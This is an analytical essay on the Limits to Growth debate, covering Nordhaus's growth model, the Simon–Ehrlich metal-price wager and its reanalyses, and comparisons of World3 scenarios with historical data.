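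Nordhaus also doubted that anyone could understand a model as complicated as World3. He illustrated the difficulty with a tiny model economy in which births rise with income and each extra worker adds less output than the last. One set of constants produced steady growth, another regular swings, and a third fluctuations with no pattern. World3 does not seem to behave this way, since more than 95 per cent of the million runs by Heath and colleagues had nearly the same shape.

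### Four conditions under which growth must fail

The more valuable part of the 1992 paper is a small growth model that reproduces World3's pessimistic results and then reverses them. Output in the model depends on labour, natural resources, land, capital and the level of technology. Nordhaus calls an input essential if the elasticity of substitution between it and the others is below one. Production then needs some minimum amount of that input, however much of the others is available.

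He found four "lethal conditions", each of which makes growth fail if technology does not improve:

- Natural resources are essential. Output eventually shrinks as fast as resource use does.
- Land is essential for food. Output stops growing, and income per person falls as fast as population grows.
- Population grows whenever income rises. People multiply until they are back at subsistence, as Malthus predicted. If resources are essential too, the population the world can support dwindles towards extinction.
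- Pollution rises in fixed proportion to output, builds up, and becomes catastrophic above some threshold. Output then has a ceiling.

The fourth condition gives a simple formula:

maximum output = yearly removal rate × threshold ÷ pollution per unit of output.

Nordhaus used carbon dioxide to illustrate a pollution threshold, which he assumed was a doubling of its concentration in the air. Doubling it would add about 600 billion tons of carbon. If carbon stays in the air for about 120 years, nature removes 5 billion tons a year at that level. Only two-thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year without crossing the threshold, about a quarter more than in 1992. He stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic. Fossil fuels alone now release more than 10 billion tons of carbon a year, well above the limit in his example.

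The four conditions explain why the remedies in the 1972 book only postponed collapse. Doubling a resource stock or a crop yield does not change whether resources or land are essential. The conditions also show that economists could not dismiss the warning by pointing to markets. Nordhaus wrote, "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it."

### How much technical progress would be enough

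Nordhaus then changed two assumptions. He added steady technical progress, and he set the elasticity of substitution at one, which gives what economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × resources^0.1 × land^0.1 × capital^0.2.

The exponents are roughly the shares of income that each input earned. An exponent of 0.1 means that 1 per cent more of the resource adds about 0.1 per cent to output. Let technology improve by h per cent a year, population grow by n per cent, and resource use fall by d per cent as the stock shrinks. Land is fixed, so it adds nothing to growth, and

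growth of output = h + 0.6n − 0.1d + 0.2 × growth of capital.

Nordhaus assumed that capital grows as fast as output. Moving the capital term to the left leaves 0.8 times the growth of output on that side. Dividing by 0.8 and subtracting population growth gives

growth of output per person = (h − 0.2n − 0.1d) ÷ 0.8.

The 0.2 in front of n is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2, the combined share of land and resources. It measures the loss from having more people share the same land and resources. Nordhaus took population growth of 1 per cent and a fall in resource use of 0.5 per cent a year. Income per person therefore grows as long as

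h > (1 − 0.6 − 0.2) × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year.

With no technical progress, income per person falls by 0.31 per cent a year, or about a quarter over a century. With technical progress of 1 per cent a year, it grows by 0.94 per cent a year. Total factor productivity, the usual measure of technical progress, had grown by 1 to 2 per cent a year in developed countries, four to eight times the rate needed to keep income per person from falling.

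The comparison is slightly too favourable, because productivity figures often leave out natural resources, whose use was growing every year. If resource use grew at 4 per cent a year, it accounted for about 0.4 points of the measured progress. The remaining 0.6 to 1.6 per cent is still well above the threshold. But with population growing at 2 per cent and resource use falling at 2 per cent, the threshold would rise to 0.6 per cent, leaving little or no margin at the lower end of that range.

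### The cost of limits up to 2050

The threshold describes a simplified economy, so Nordhaus also estimated how much actual limits would slow growth between 1980 and 2050. For each limit, he compared a world in which the resource becomes scarcer with one in which it stays available at its current cost. For energy, he used a model he had built in the 1970s and gave one version an infinite supply of cheap fuel.

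| Source of the limit | Output lost in 2050 | Growth lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 points |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 points |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 points |
| Global warming | 2.0% | 0.029 points |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 points |
| Total | 19.4% | 0.31 points |

The losses in the middle column compound, so they do not add up exactly to the total. Without the limits, income per person would grow by 1.6 per cent a year and roughly triple in seventy years. With them, it still grows by 1.29 per cent a year and reaches about two and a half times its starting level.

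Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative. They left out the loss of tropical forests and species, and they described rich countries better than poor ones. The energy estimate, half of the total, predates shale drilling and cheap solar power, which have probably lowered the cost of scarcity.

Martin Weitzman, the other main commentator on the paper, argued that spending on pollution control understates what pollution costs. When cleaning up is difficult, a sensible society also accepts slower growth, and that loss does not appear in any budget. He suggested that the true cost could be two or three times the spending. Tripling the entry for local pollution raises the total from 0.31 to about 0.40 points.

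Keen's criticism of the warming estimate is more serious. He argues that errors by economists, including Nordhaus, understate the damage at least tenfold. If warming cost 20 per cent of output in 2050 instead of 2 per cent, the total loss of growth would nearly double to 0.6 points a year, and income per person would still grow by about 1 per cent a year. But Keen also believes that the damage could threaten the survival of civilisation, and a yearly loss of growth cannot represent a catastrophe of that kind. The overall estimate is reasonable evidence against a collapse from scarce minerals but much weaker evidence against a collapse from pollution.

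### Can capital replace resources?

Nordhaus's low threshold depends on an elasticity of substitution of one. He granted that with a lower elasticity the lethal conditions return, and that theory alone could not settle the matter. The table below shows how the elasticity affects the amount of all other inputs an economy needs to keep output constant as it uses less of a resource that initially accounts for a tenth of total income.

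| Resource use (now = 1) | Other inputs needed, elasticity 1 | Other inputs needed, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 1/5 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 1/8 | 1.26 | 4.50 |
| 1/10 | 1.29 | Impossible |
| 1/100 | 1.67 | Impossible |

The two economies look almost the same until resource use has fallen by half. Past experience is therefore little evidence of which one we live in, because the world has never had to cut its total use of materials that much.

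An economy with a low elasticity of substitution can still avoid decline if technology improves fast enough. When the resource is essential, long-run output grows at the rate of technical progress minus the rate at which resource use declines. With Nordhaus's figures, technology must improve by 1.5 per cent a year to keep income per person steady, which is six times the threshold he calculated. That rate is in the middle of the range developed countries had achieved, so the outcome is uncertain.

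The economists John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated from American data that capital and labour can hardly replace energy at all in the short run, which contradicts the convenient assumption that the elasticity of substitution is one. But after the oil price rise of 1973, technology began to save energy much faster than before, which supports the critics' belief that scarcity directs research.

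Solow argued in his 1973 lecture that if other inputs could easily replace resources, the world could in effect do without them, and exhaustion would be "just an event, not a catastrophe", but that catastrophe was unavoidable if output per unit of resources had an upper bound. He thought the evidence favoured substitution. Weitzman later calculated, according to eoinaldo, that technical progress was perhaps 40 times larger than needed to offset the depletion of minerals.

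### The ecological economists' answer

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-American economist, thought the production function was wrong. Every economic process turns concentrated energy and materials into waste, which raises entropy. Machines and workers only carry out this transformation, so they cannot replace the materials they transform. Building machines also uses resources. Georgescu-Roegen called it a "conjuring trick" to let resource use fall towards zero while capital made up the difference.

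Herman Daly, who had studied under Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, compared the Cobb–Douglas economy to a cook who bakes a cake without flour or eggs, and makes a larger one by stirring faster in a bigger bowl. Daly argued that capital and resources are mostly complements. More fishing boats do not increase the catch when few fish are left, and more sawmills do not replace a forest.

Nordhaus answered the entropy argument in his 1992 paper by estimating that entropy would not slow growth at all. Most of the concentrated energy that people can use up is in fuels, and the table above already counts fuel scarcity. The sun also supplies vast amounts of new energy. Georgescu-Roegen had written that the earth's entire stock of resources was equivalent to only a few days of sunlight. This is a good reply on energy, but it does not show that capital can replace materials.

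The Old Canard (2015) describes a 1997 journal forum between the two sides, "Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz". Joseph Stiglitz, who like Solow had published growth models with exhaustible resources in 1974, explained that such models were meant for the next fifty or sixty years. Solow replied that the important substitution was of renewable resources for nonrenewable ones. Daly's cake analogy is a poor objection to this, because a baker who runs out of one kind of flour can use another. The analogy still applies to things that have no substitute, such as phosphorus in farming or a stable climate.

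The same disagreement affects views on what people owe later generations. Solow (1992), in *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, held that each generation should pass on a general capacity to produce well-being, and could use up a mine if it invested the proceeds in something equally useful. Daly wanted people to preserve natural capital separately because he thought factories and schools could not replace it. Solow's rule suits resources with substitutes, such as copper, but Daly's is a better fit for the ozone layer because it has no substitute.

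Weitzman suggested that ecologists and economists started from different experiences. Ecologists see every species they study reach the carrying capacity of its habitat, while economists see two centuries in which people overcame one obstacle after another. He reminded his colleagues that nineteenth-century economists had also expected growth to end, and wondered whether the profession might change its mind again. Some economists have changed their views a little. Solow never withdrew his judgement that the book's message was "mostly hot air", but he later thought that the resource-intensive growth of China and India might have changed the situation. In 2026 Stiglitz signed an article in the *Guardian* that called economic growth a doomed strategy.

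## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and the record of metal prices

Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon, two professors, bet money on whether resources could run short, a question that economists and ecologists were then debating. Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, had become famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned of mass famine. He expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer and therefore more expensive. Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, agreed that shortages raise prices for a while, but argued that people then use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, so that prices end up lower than before the shortage.

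The bet tested a claim that Ehrlich shared with the modellers, that using up minerals makes what remains more costly to extract. It did not test World3 itself, which has no prices and which Ehrlich had not helped to build. Extraction costs in World3 do not start to rise until long after 1990, so someone who accepted the model would have had no reason to take Ehrlich's side in a bet on the 1980s.

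### The terms

Simon offered in *Social Science Quarterly* to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials free of government control would not rise in the long run. His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with two other scientists, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. According to *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020), Simon then cut the stake to $1,000 because only the principle mattered to him, and Ehrlich's group complained about the reduction.

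The two sides imagined buying $200 worth of each metal at the 1980 price. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay it. Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future* describes this as a futures contract that obliged Simon to sell the metals in 1990 at 1980 prices. Ehrlich's group could lose at most the value of the basket, because prices cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

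One clause would have cancelled the bet if the United States had been at war on 24 September 1990. American troops were then gathering in Saudi Arabia after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but the fighting did not begin until January 1991.

### The $576.07 cheque

After inflation, all five metals were cheaper in 1990 than in 1980. Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990. The table uses average prices for the two years. The figures for tin and tungsten come from USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013), adjusted for a 59 per cent rise in American consumer prices. The rest come from Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025).

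| Metal | Price change after inflation, 1980–1990 | Loss on $200, in 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Tin | −71% | $142 |
| Tungsten | −70% | $141 |
| Copper | −24% | $48 |
| Nickel | Slightly down | Small |
| Chromium | Slightly down | Small |

Sources disagree about how far the price of the basket fell. Ritchie and Reason both take the $576 payment on a $1,000 basket to mean a fall of 58 per cent. Pooley and Tupy give 36 per cent, and Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* says the cheque reflected a fall of that size.

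The two figures agree if the cheque was in 1990 dollars. *Betting against* (2006), a blog post that reworks the bet with USGS prices, treats it that way. A basket that cost $1,000 in 1980 had to cost about $1,587 in 1990 to keep up with inflation, so $576 in 1990 was worth $363 in 1980 dollars, or 36 per cent of the stake.

The prices of the individual metals support this reading. Tin, tungsten and copper lost about $331 between them, which leaves $32 for nickel and chromium, or 8 per cent each. That fits Ritchie's description of them as slightly cheaper. If the cheque had been in 1980 dollars, nickel and chromium would each have had to lose more than 60 per cent. The figures for single metals are less certain than the total, because quoted prices vary by product and month. *Simon vs Ehrlich*, an account from an internet mailing list, reports that chromium fell from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound,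 a drop of 40 per cent after inflation.

If the cheque was in 1990 dollars, the basket cost about $1,011 in 1990, almost the same number of dollars as in 1980. Copper's price fell 24 per cent after inflation, which means that it rose by about a fifth in dollars. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) therefore cannot be right when they write in *Luck or skill?* that all five prices fell even before correction for inflation. Simon won because metal prices on average barely changed while other prices rose.

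### Why the metals became cheaper

Ehrlich's group bought at a bad time. Tin was at a record high in 1980, and chromium had reached one in the late 1970s. *Betting against* compares buying metals in 1980 to buying shares in September 1929. Expensive oil had raised the cost of mining and smelting, but oil became cheap again in the 1980s. A sharp recession in 1981 and 1982 also cut demand for metals.

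Copper companies had expanded in the late 1970s, when supplies were short, and the new mines reached full output just as the recession began. According to USGS, the resulting surplus held prices down for five years and at first shut down about a third of American mine production. Few companies then opened new mines, and copper was scarce again from 1987 to 1990. Because the market was tight at both ends of the bet, the fall in copper's price was not simply a drop from a boom to a slump.

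The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* credits a new way of extracting copper from oxide ores, in which acid dissolves the metal and an electric current recovers it. A mine in Arizona had used the process since 1968, although the article dates the first plant to 1982. The process spread widely in the 1980s and helped make copper cheaper.

Tin was expensive in 1980 partly because governments kept the price up. Since 1956 the International Tin Council, an organisation of producing and consuming countries, had bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. During the recession it borrowed heavily to keep buying, and in late 1985 it reached its credit limit. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for about three years, and the average American price fell from $5.96 a pound in 1985 to $3.83 in 1986. Meanwhile Brazil had begun mining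 rich new deposits and came to produce about a quarter of the world's tin, and food companies were switching from tin to aluminium and plastic packaging.

Tungsten became cheaper mainly because China exported more and more of it at low prices. The price kept falling from 1988 to 1990 even though Western industry was using a lot of the metal. The Adam Smith Institute also blames the collapse of the Soviet Union, but the USGS dates the start of tungsten exports from the former Soviet countries to 1992, after the bet ended.

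Simon had predicted new deposits, better extraction and substitutes, but not the recession or the failure of the tin council. The council failed partly, however, because its high price had attracted new producers. Tin and tungsten accounted for $283 of the $363 loss. Governments intervened heavily in both markets, although Simon had offered to bet only on materials free of government control. The other three metals lost about $80 on $600, or 13 per cent. Ritchie notes that nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended in 1989.

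### Replaying the bet over other decades

Kiel and colleagues tested whether Simon was lucky by repeating the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. For each starting year, they imagined buying equal dollar amounts of the five metals and adjusted later prices for inflation using the consumer price index. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 84 bets lasting 25 years. The period from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

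Later researchers changed the period, the method or the way of correcting prices:

| Study | Method | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | All ten-year periods, 1900–2008, corrected for inflation | Ehrlich, 61.6% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110 ten-year periods ending by 2019, prices divided by blue-collar pay | Simon, 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy | The same, without 37 war years | Simon, 69.9% |
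| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated price histories | Ehrlich, 63% |
| Ritchie | Each metal separately, by calendar decade since 1900, corrected for inflation | About even |

The 99 periods in Kiel and colleagues' study overlap, so they contain much less information than 99 separate bets. Those years contain only ten full decades that don't overlap. A fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time, so the study's result is weak evidence that Ehrlich had better odds.

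The basket also gives Ehrlich a built-in advantage. Suppose copper doubles in price while tin halves. The $200 of copper becomes $400 and the $200 of tin becomes $100, so the pair rises in value from $400 to $500. When prices scatter widely without any trend, a basket of equal dollar amounts tends to gain. This probably explains part of the difference between the results of Kiel and colleagues, who scored the whole basket, and those of Ritchie, who scored each metal separately.

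Pooley and Tupy's exclusion of war years is hard to justify. The war clause in the contract applied only to the settlement date, and Simon and Ehrlich had no reason to expect anyone to use it to select decades. The excluded years include the War on Terror, which overlapped with the metal boom of the 2000s. That boom came mainly from rapid growth in China, so the exclusion removes some of the results most favorable to Ehrlich for a reason largely unrelated to them.

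Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analysed the bet as an investment in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals short, so he gained if their prices fell. They concluded that Simon should have insisted on as many materials as possible, since five metals can easily move against a general trend by chance. With the information available in 1980, Ehrlich could have chosen a better mixture of metals at the same level of risk. A broader basket would still have lost that decade, though by less. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) quotes their estimate that Simon would win only 37 per cent of the time if the two men repeated the bet.

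Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, used a broader index of 42 commodities compiled by the economist David Jacks. Simon would have won a bet on this index between 1980 and 1990, and again between 1990 and 2000.

### The five metals up to 2026

Metal prices rise and fall in long waves. Rossen (2014), in *What are metal prices like?*, studied monthly prices of 20 metals from 1910 to 2011 and confirmed earlier findings of four "super cycles", which last between 20 and 70 years. Growth in Europe, the United States and Japan drove the earlier cycles, and China's growth drove the one that began around 1999. Earlier researchers had dated the end of the third upswing to about 1977, which means Ehrlich bet on rising prices about three years after it ended.

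After the bet, prices kept falling until about 2000, then rose steeply with Chinese demand. By 2010 copper, nickel and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980. Most prices declined again during the 2010s. Kirchner found that in 2024 only copper and chromium were above their 1980 levels in real terms, and that the index of 42 commodities was below its 1980 level.

Consumer prices in early 2026 were nearly four times as high as in 1980. The table shows what four of the metals would have had to cost to match their 1980 price, and roughly what they did cost. (Companies sell chromium in several forms with very different prices, so its figures are hard to compare.)

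| Metal | 1980 price in 2026 dollars | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, per pound | $4.00 | $4.10 | $5.90 |
| Nickel, per pound | $11.70 | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| Tin, per pound | $33.40 | $13.50 | $22 |
| Tungsten, per metric ton unit | $566 | $335 | More than $800 |

(The 1980 tungsten price is for ore, and the later ones are for ammonium paratungstate, the processed form that companies now use as the benchmark.)

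At January 2025 prices, $800 invested in these four metals in 1980 would have been worth about $530 in 1980 dollars, and Simon would have been far ahead. A year later it would have been worth more than $800, and Ehrlich would have been slightly ahead. The world's stock of metals hardly changed during that year. China restricted tungsten exports in February 2025, and mine accidents and uncertainty about American tariffs pushed up the price of copper.

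### Correcting for inflation or for wages

The choice of deflator, the measure used to make prices from different years comparable, matters more over a century than over a decade. Pooley and Tupy prefer time prices, the number of hours people must work to buy something. Between 1900 and 2019 the dollar price of the five-metal basket rose about 30-fold, while the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers rose about 236-fold. The time price fell by 87 per cent, so an hour's pay bought 7.8 times as much metal.

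Consumer prices also rose about 30-fold over those years. Corrected for inflation, then, the basket cost roughly the same in 2019 as in 1900. The two measures are connected by

price in hours of work = price after inflation ÷ hourly pay after inflation.

The first term on the right hardly changed, so almost the entire fall in the time price comes from the rise in real wages.

Nordhaus had used the same approach in 1992 with American prices from 1870 to 1989, divided by hourly earnings in manufacturing. The results look very different from a series corrected for inflation alone:

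| Resource | Period | Price measured against | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five metals of the bet | 1900–2019 | Consumer prices | About none |
| Five metals of the bet | 1900–2019 | Blue-collar pay | −87% |
| Copper, iron ore, lead and zinc | About a century to 1989 | Manufacturing wages | −1.6% to −2.4% a year |
| Oil and coal | 1880–1970 | Manufacturing wages | −80% to −85% |

At Nordhaus's rates, the prices of the four major minerals fell by 80 to 91 per cent relative to wages over a century. The decline largely stopped around 1970. Most of his resources then held steady or became more expensive relative to wages, though only zinc and standing timber rose sharply. Timber, a renewable resource unlike the minerals, was the only one of his resources whose price clearly rose relative to wages over the whole period, by 1.5 per cent a year from 1910 to 1986.

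Which measure is better depends on the question. A price divided by wages shows how long people must work to buy a metal, which is close to the concern in World3 that extraction will absorb a growing share of the economy's effort. But this measure falls for almost anything whose production becomes more efficient, even if depletion is slowing the improvement. A price corrected for inflation compares the metal with other goods. If depletion had held back progress in mining while other industries improved, metals would have become more expensive relative to those goods. Ritchie's series shows little such change since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Mining technique has therefore improved about as fast as technique elsewhere in the economy, despite poorer ores.

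This conclusion depends on an accurate consumer price index. In 1996 a commission of economists led by Michael Boskin told the US Senate that the index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, mainly because it missed improvements in quality and shifts to cheaper goods. With that correction, the real price of the basket in the bet would have fallen by about 29 per cent instead of 36, and Simon would still have won. But if even half of that error applied to every year since 1900, metals whose real price seems flat would have become almost twice as expensive relative to other goods. Nobody knows how large the error was in the early decades.

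The measured trend also depends on the years chosen. Kirchner notes that most studies up to the late 1990s found falling commodity prices, but the late 1990s were a low point in the cycle. Later results are more mixed. Jacks finds a modest upward trend since 1950, while Pretis and colleagues found almost no significant trends. Rossen found that the long-run trend of most metals changed direction several times within a century. None of this research shows a lasting rise in prices comparable to the rise in extraction costs that ends growth in World3.

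### The rematch that never happened

Simon offered to repeat the bet for $20,000, again letting his opponents choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich declined. In 1995 Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, offered instead to bet on 15 trends over the following decade. Among other things, they expected temperatures, carbon dioxide levels, AIDS deaths and the gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity to increase, and the amounts of fertile cropland and ocean fish caught per person to fall.

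Simon refused, saying it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and the others wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, food supply and deaths from skin cancer. According to Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?*, Ehrlich's side had hoped either to win $10,000 to $15,000 for environmental charities or to show that Simon would not back up his rhetoric. They also called bets a poor way to settle disputes about the human future.

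Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. According to the summary of their results in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets between 1994 and 2004 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent data, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three. Simon would have won on nearly all the measures he suggested himself, and only the skin cancer rate went against him. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018.

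Each side had offered terms that both sides expected to favour the proposer. Cropland per person, for instance, falls almost automatically when population grows, even if harvests rise. Simon's measures were no better as a test of World3. In the standard run, food per person keeps rising until about 2015, so Simon would have won a bet on food supply in 2004 even if the world had followed the model.

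### What ten years of prices can show

After losing, Ehrlich said the bet meant nothing. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. In a newspaper column, Donella Meadows (1991), lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, wrote that better technology and Simon's lucky timing had probably both played a part in the result. She also reported a third explanation, that Ehrlich had chosen the wrong measure because prices hardly reflect physical scarcity until a resource is nearly used up. On this view, he should have bet on ore grades, the capital needed to produce a ton of metal or the effort needed to find the next deposit. Meadows noted that society did little to collect such figures.

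She had a good point about the capital needed per ton. World3 calculates something close to this, and there is still no standard statistic for it. The claim about prices is less convincing. Under Hotelling's rule, prices should rise early unless mine owners fail to foresee the scarcity. If a theory predicts low metal prices right up to the crisis, low prices are not evidence for or against it, and its supporters need another measurement to show that a crisis is coming.

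Ten years is also too short to separate a slow trend from market fluctuations. In Pooley and Tupy's figures, the basket became cheaper in working time by an average of 16 per cent a decade between 1900 and 2019, yet Simon won only 54.2 per cent of their ten-year bets with the war years included. If a trend that large barely improves his odds, a single result is very weak evidence for a smaller trend in either direction. Simon's original challenge was about the long run, and he agreed to terms that suited neither his theory nor Ehrlich's.

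A sudden rise in costs, however, would be easy to detect within a decade. If resource use grows at 4 per cent a year from 1970, the share of capital that World3 devotes to extraction rises from 5 per cent around 2008 to 39 per cent around 2019. Since resource use and capital grow at similar rates during most of that time, the capital needed per ton rises severalfold. A bet from 2010 to 2020 would therefore have tested the model's original timetable much better than Simon and Ehrlich's bet, and Simon would probably have won it, since most real commodity prices fell during those years. Those dates favor him somewhat, because 2010 was a boom year and 2020 the year of the pandemic. And because the world has used copper and oil more slowly than the model assumed, a defender of World3 could move the steep rise in costs to the late 2020s or the 2030s. The jump in copper and tungsten prices in 2025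 is too recent, and too closely tied to trade policy and mine accidents, to count as the start of that rise.

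## Comparisons of World3's curves with fifty years of data

Metal prices test World3 only indirectly, because the model has no prices. Since 2008 several researchers have compared its curves directly with the historical record. Most find that the curves fit fairly well, but they disagree about which scenario the world is following. A good fit is weaker evidence for a coming collapse than it appears, because the scenarios look much alike until growth ends.

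### How the comparison works

A researcher first chooses a real-world data series for each variable in the model. Population is easy, because the United Nations publishes estimates. Most other variables need a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Food in World3 is in kilograms of vegetable food, for example, while the statistics are in kilocalories. Nobody measures the resource fraction or the pollution index.

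The researcher then rescales the series to match the model's value in one chosen year. This removes the difference in units but hides any error in the model's level that year, so the comparison tests only how the model and data change from that point.

The last step is to measure the gap between the two curves. Turner used measures that later studies copied:

value gap = (model − data) ÷ data, in the final year

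rate gap = (change in model − change in data) ÷ change in data, near the end of the series.

A third measure divides the typical gap over the whole period by the average of the data. Turner treated value gaps and typical gaps of up to 20 per cent, and rate gaps of up to 50 per cent, as within the uncertainty of the data and the model.

The rate gap can be misleading when the data barely change. If a series rises from 100 to 101 in five years while the model's curve rises from 100 to 105, the value gap is only 4 per cent, but the rate gap is (5 − 1) ÷ 1, or 400 per cent.

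The studies compare the data with up to four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome in the 2004 version |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU, the standard run) | Historical policies continue | Collapse from resource depletion |
| BAU2 | BAU with twice the resource stock | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | BAU2 with rapid progress in recycling, pollution control and farming | Moderate decline as technology becomes costly |
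| Stabilised world (SW) | CT with two-child families, a cap on industrial output per person and more spending on services | Population and welfare level off |

The starting dates affect the results. The 1972 versions of CT and SW begin their worldwide changes in 1975, so they depart from history much sooner than the 2004 version of SW, which begins in 2002.

### Turner and the standard run

Turner compared the 1972 versions of the standard run, CT and SW with data for 1970 to 2000. He used the UN index of industrial production for industry, and literacy and electricity consumption for services. He counted only fossil fuels as resources and assumed metals would never run short, which gave the critics of *The Limits to Growth* the benefit of the doubt. His high and low estimates of the original fuel supply differed by a factor of 2.5. The table gives the value gaps for 2000, with positive numbers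 where the model is too high.

| Variable | Standard run | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | 15% | 5% | −30% |
| Death rate | 40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | 100% | 25% |
| Industrial output per person | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| Services per person | −5% to 30% | 35% to 80% | 45% to 90% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to 30% | −10% to 20% |
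| Pollution (carbon dioxide) | 15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run clearly fits best, but it matches population exactly only because its birth and death rates are both too high and the errors cancel. Several of its rates of change also fall outside the 50 per cent limit, including those for the death rate, resources and pollution.

The modellers had calibrated World3 on data up to 1970, so its curves for population, food and industry were a successful thirty-year forecast. Extending the growth rates of 1970 would have done worse. Population growing at 2.1 per cent a year would have been about 10 per cent too high by 2000. Industrial production growing at 7 per cent a year would have made industrial output per person more than twice as high as it was.

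Turner's comparison provides less evidence about limits. CT and SW assume that in 1975 the world cut pollution per unit of output by three-quarters and made other sweeping changes. Their poor fit mainly confirms that the world did not adopt those policies.

Turner left out BAU2, the scenario most like the standard run. He estimated that between 76 and 91 per cent of the original fuel was still in the ground in 2000, whereas the standard run had about 72 per cent of resources remaining. Doubling the initial stock with the same consumption would have left about 86 per cent, which is within his range. His resource data fit BAU2 better than the standard run, and he could hardly have distinguished the two scenarios with his other data.

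Turner repeated the comparison in 2012 and 2014 and again found the standard run closest. In a Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, Branderhorst (2020) counted the variables for which each scenario came closest in the 2014 comparison. Including ties, the standard run came closest for six, the comprehensive technology scenario for three and the stabilized world scenario for one, with two undecided. When Branderhorst repeated the count with data available in 2019, comprehensive technology came closest for four and the standard run for three.

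### Herrington's tally

Branderhorst turned the thesis into a journal article under the name Gaya Herrington while working at the accounting firm KPMG. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) used the 2004 version of the model and added BAU2. It also covers human welfare and the ecological footprint, two variables that the modellers introduced in 2004. Human welfare corresponds to the UN's Human Development Index of income, education and life expectancy. The ecological footprint is an estimate of how much of the planet's biological capacity people use. Most series run from 1990 to a year between 2015 and 2020.

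These are some of the value gaps at the end of the series:

| Variable | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Industrial output per person (production index) | −11% | −7% | −6% | −9% |
| Industrial output per person (fixed investment) | 3% | 13% | 13% | 2% |
| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Ecological footprint | 15% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
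| Pollution (carbon dioxide) | 64% | 65% | 64% | 68% |

All these gaps except the one for carbon dioxide are within the 20 per cent limit, and the four scenarios usually differ by only a few points. Herrington counted a scenario as the closest fit for a variable if it came closer than the others and at least one proxy passed every test, and she counted ties for each tied scenario. CT was closest for seven variables, BAU2 for six, BAU for four and SW for three. No scenario passed for the other two variables.

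From this ranking, Herrington concluded that growth would stop within a decade or so, because it does so in both CT and BAU2. The data could not show whether a collapse would follow, because BAU2 ends in one and CT does not. SW fitted least well, but Herrington thought society could still move towards it by acting soon.

The ranking is fragile, as Herrington acknowledged. Because the values were so similar, the rate gap usually decided the result. CT led BAU2 only because its rate gap for human welfare, 40 per cent, was within the 50 per cent limit, while BAU2's was 62 per cent. One more year of data could have reversed that. BAU's rate gap for the death rate was −109 per cent in the thesis, a clear failure, but −12 per cent in the article a few months later.

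Herrington also mistakenly gave BAU and BAU2 the same curve for the fraction of resources remaining, because both start at 1 in 1900. If two worlds use resources at the same rate, the fraction remaining falls half as fast in the one with twice the stock. With use growing at 4 per cent a year from 1970, about 45 per cent of the original stock would remain in 2015, compared with 72 per cent of a doubled stock.

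BAU therefore probably scored better on resources than it should have. In Branderhorst's rerun with the 1972 model, the standard run had 27 to 45 per cent less of its resources left than the estimates implied. Correcting the mistake would strengthen the conclusion that BAU is not the closest scenario, but it would make the world look richer in resources without making it look safer from pollution.

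### Refitting the model's constants

Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) started from World3's BAU2 scenario and fitted 16 of the model's constants to data for 1995 to 2012 on population, births, life expectancy, industrial output, services and farmland.

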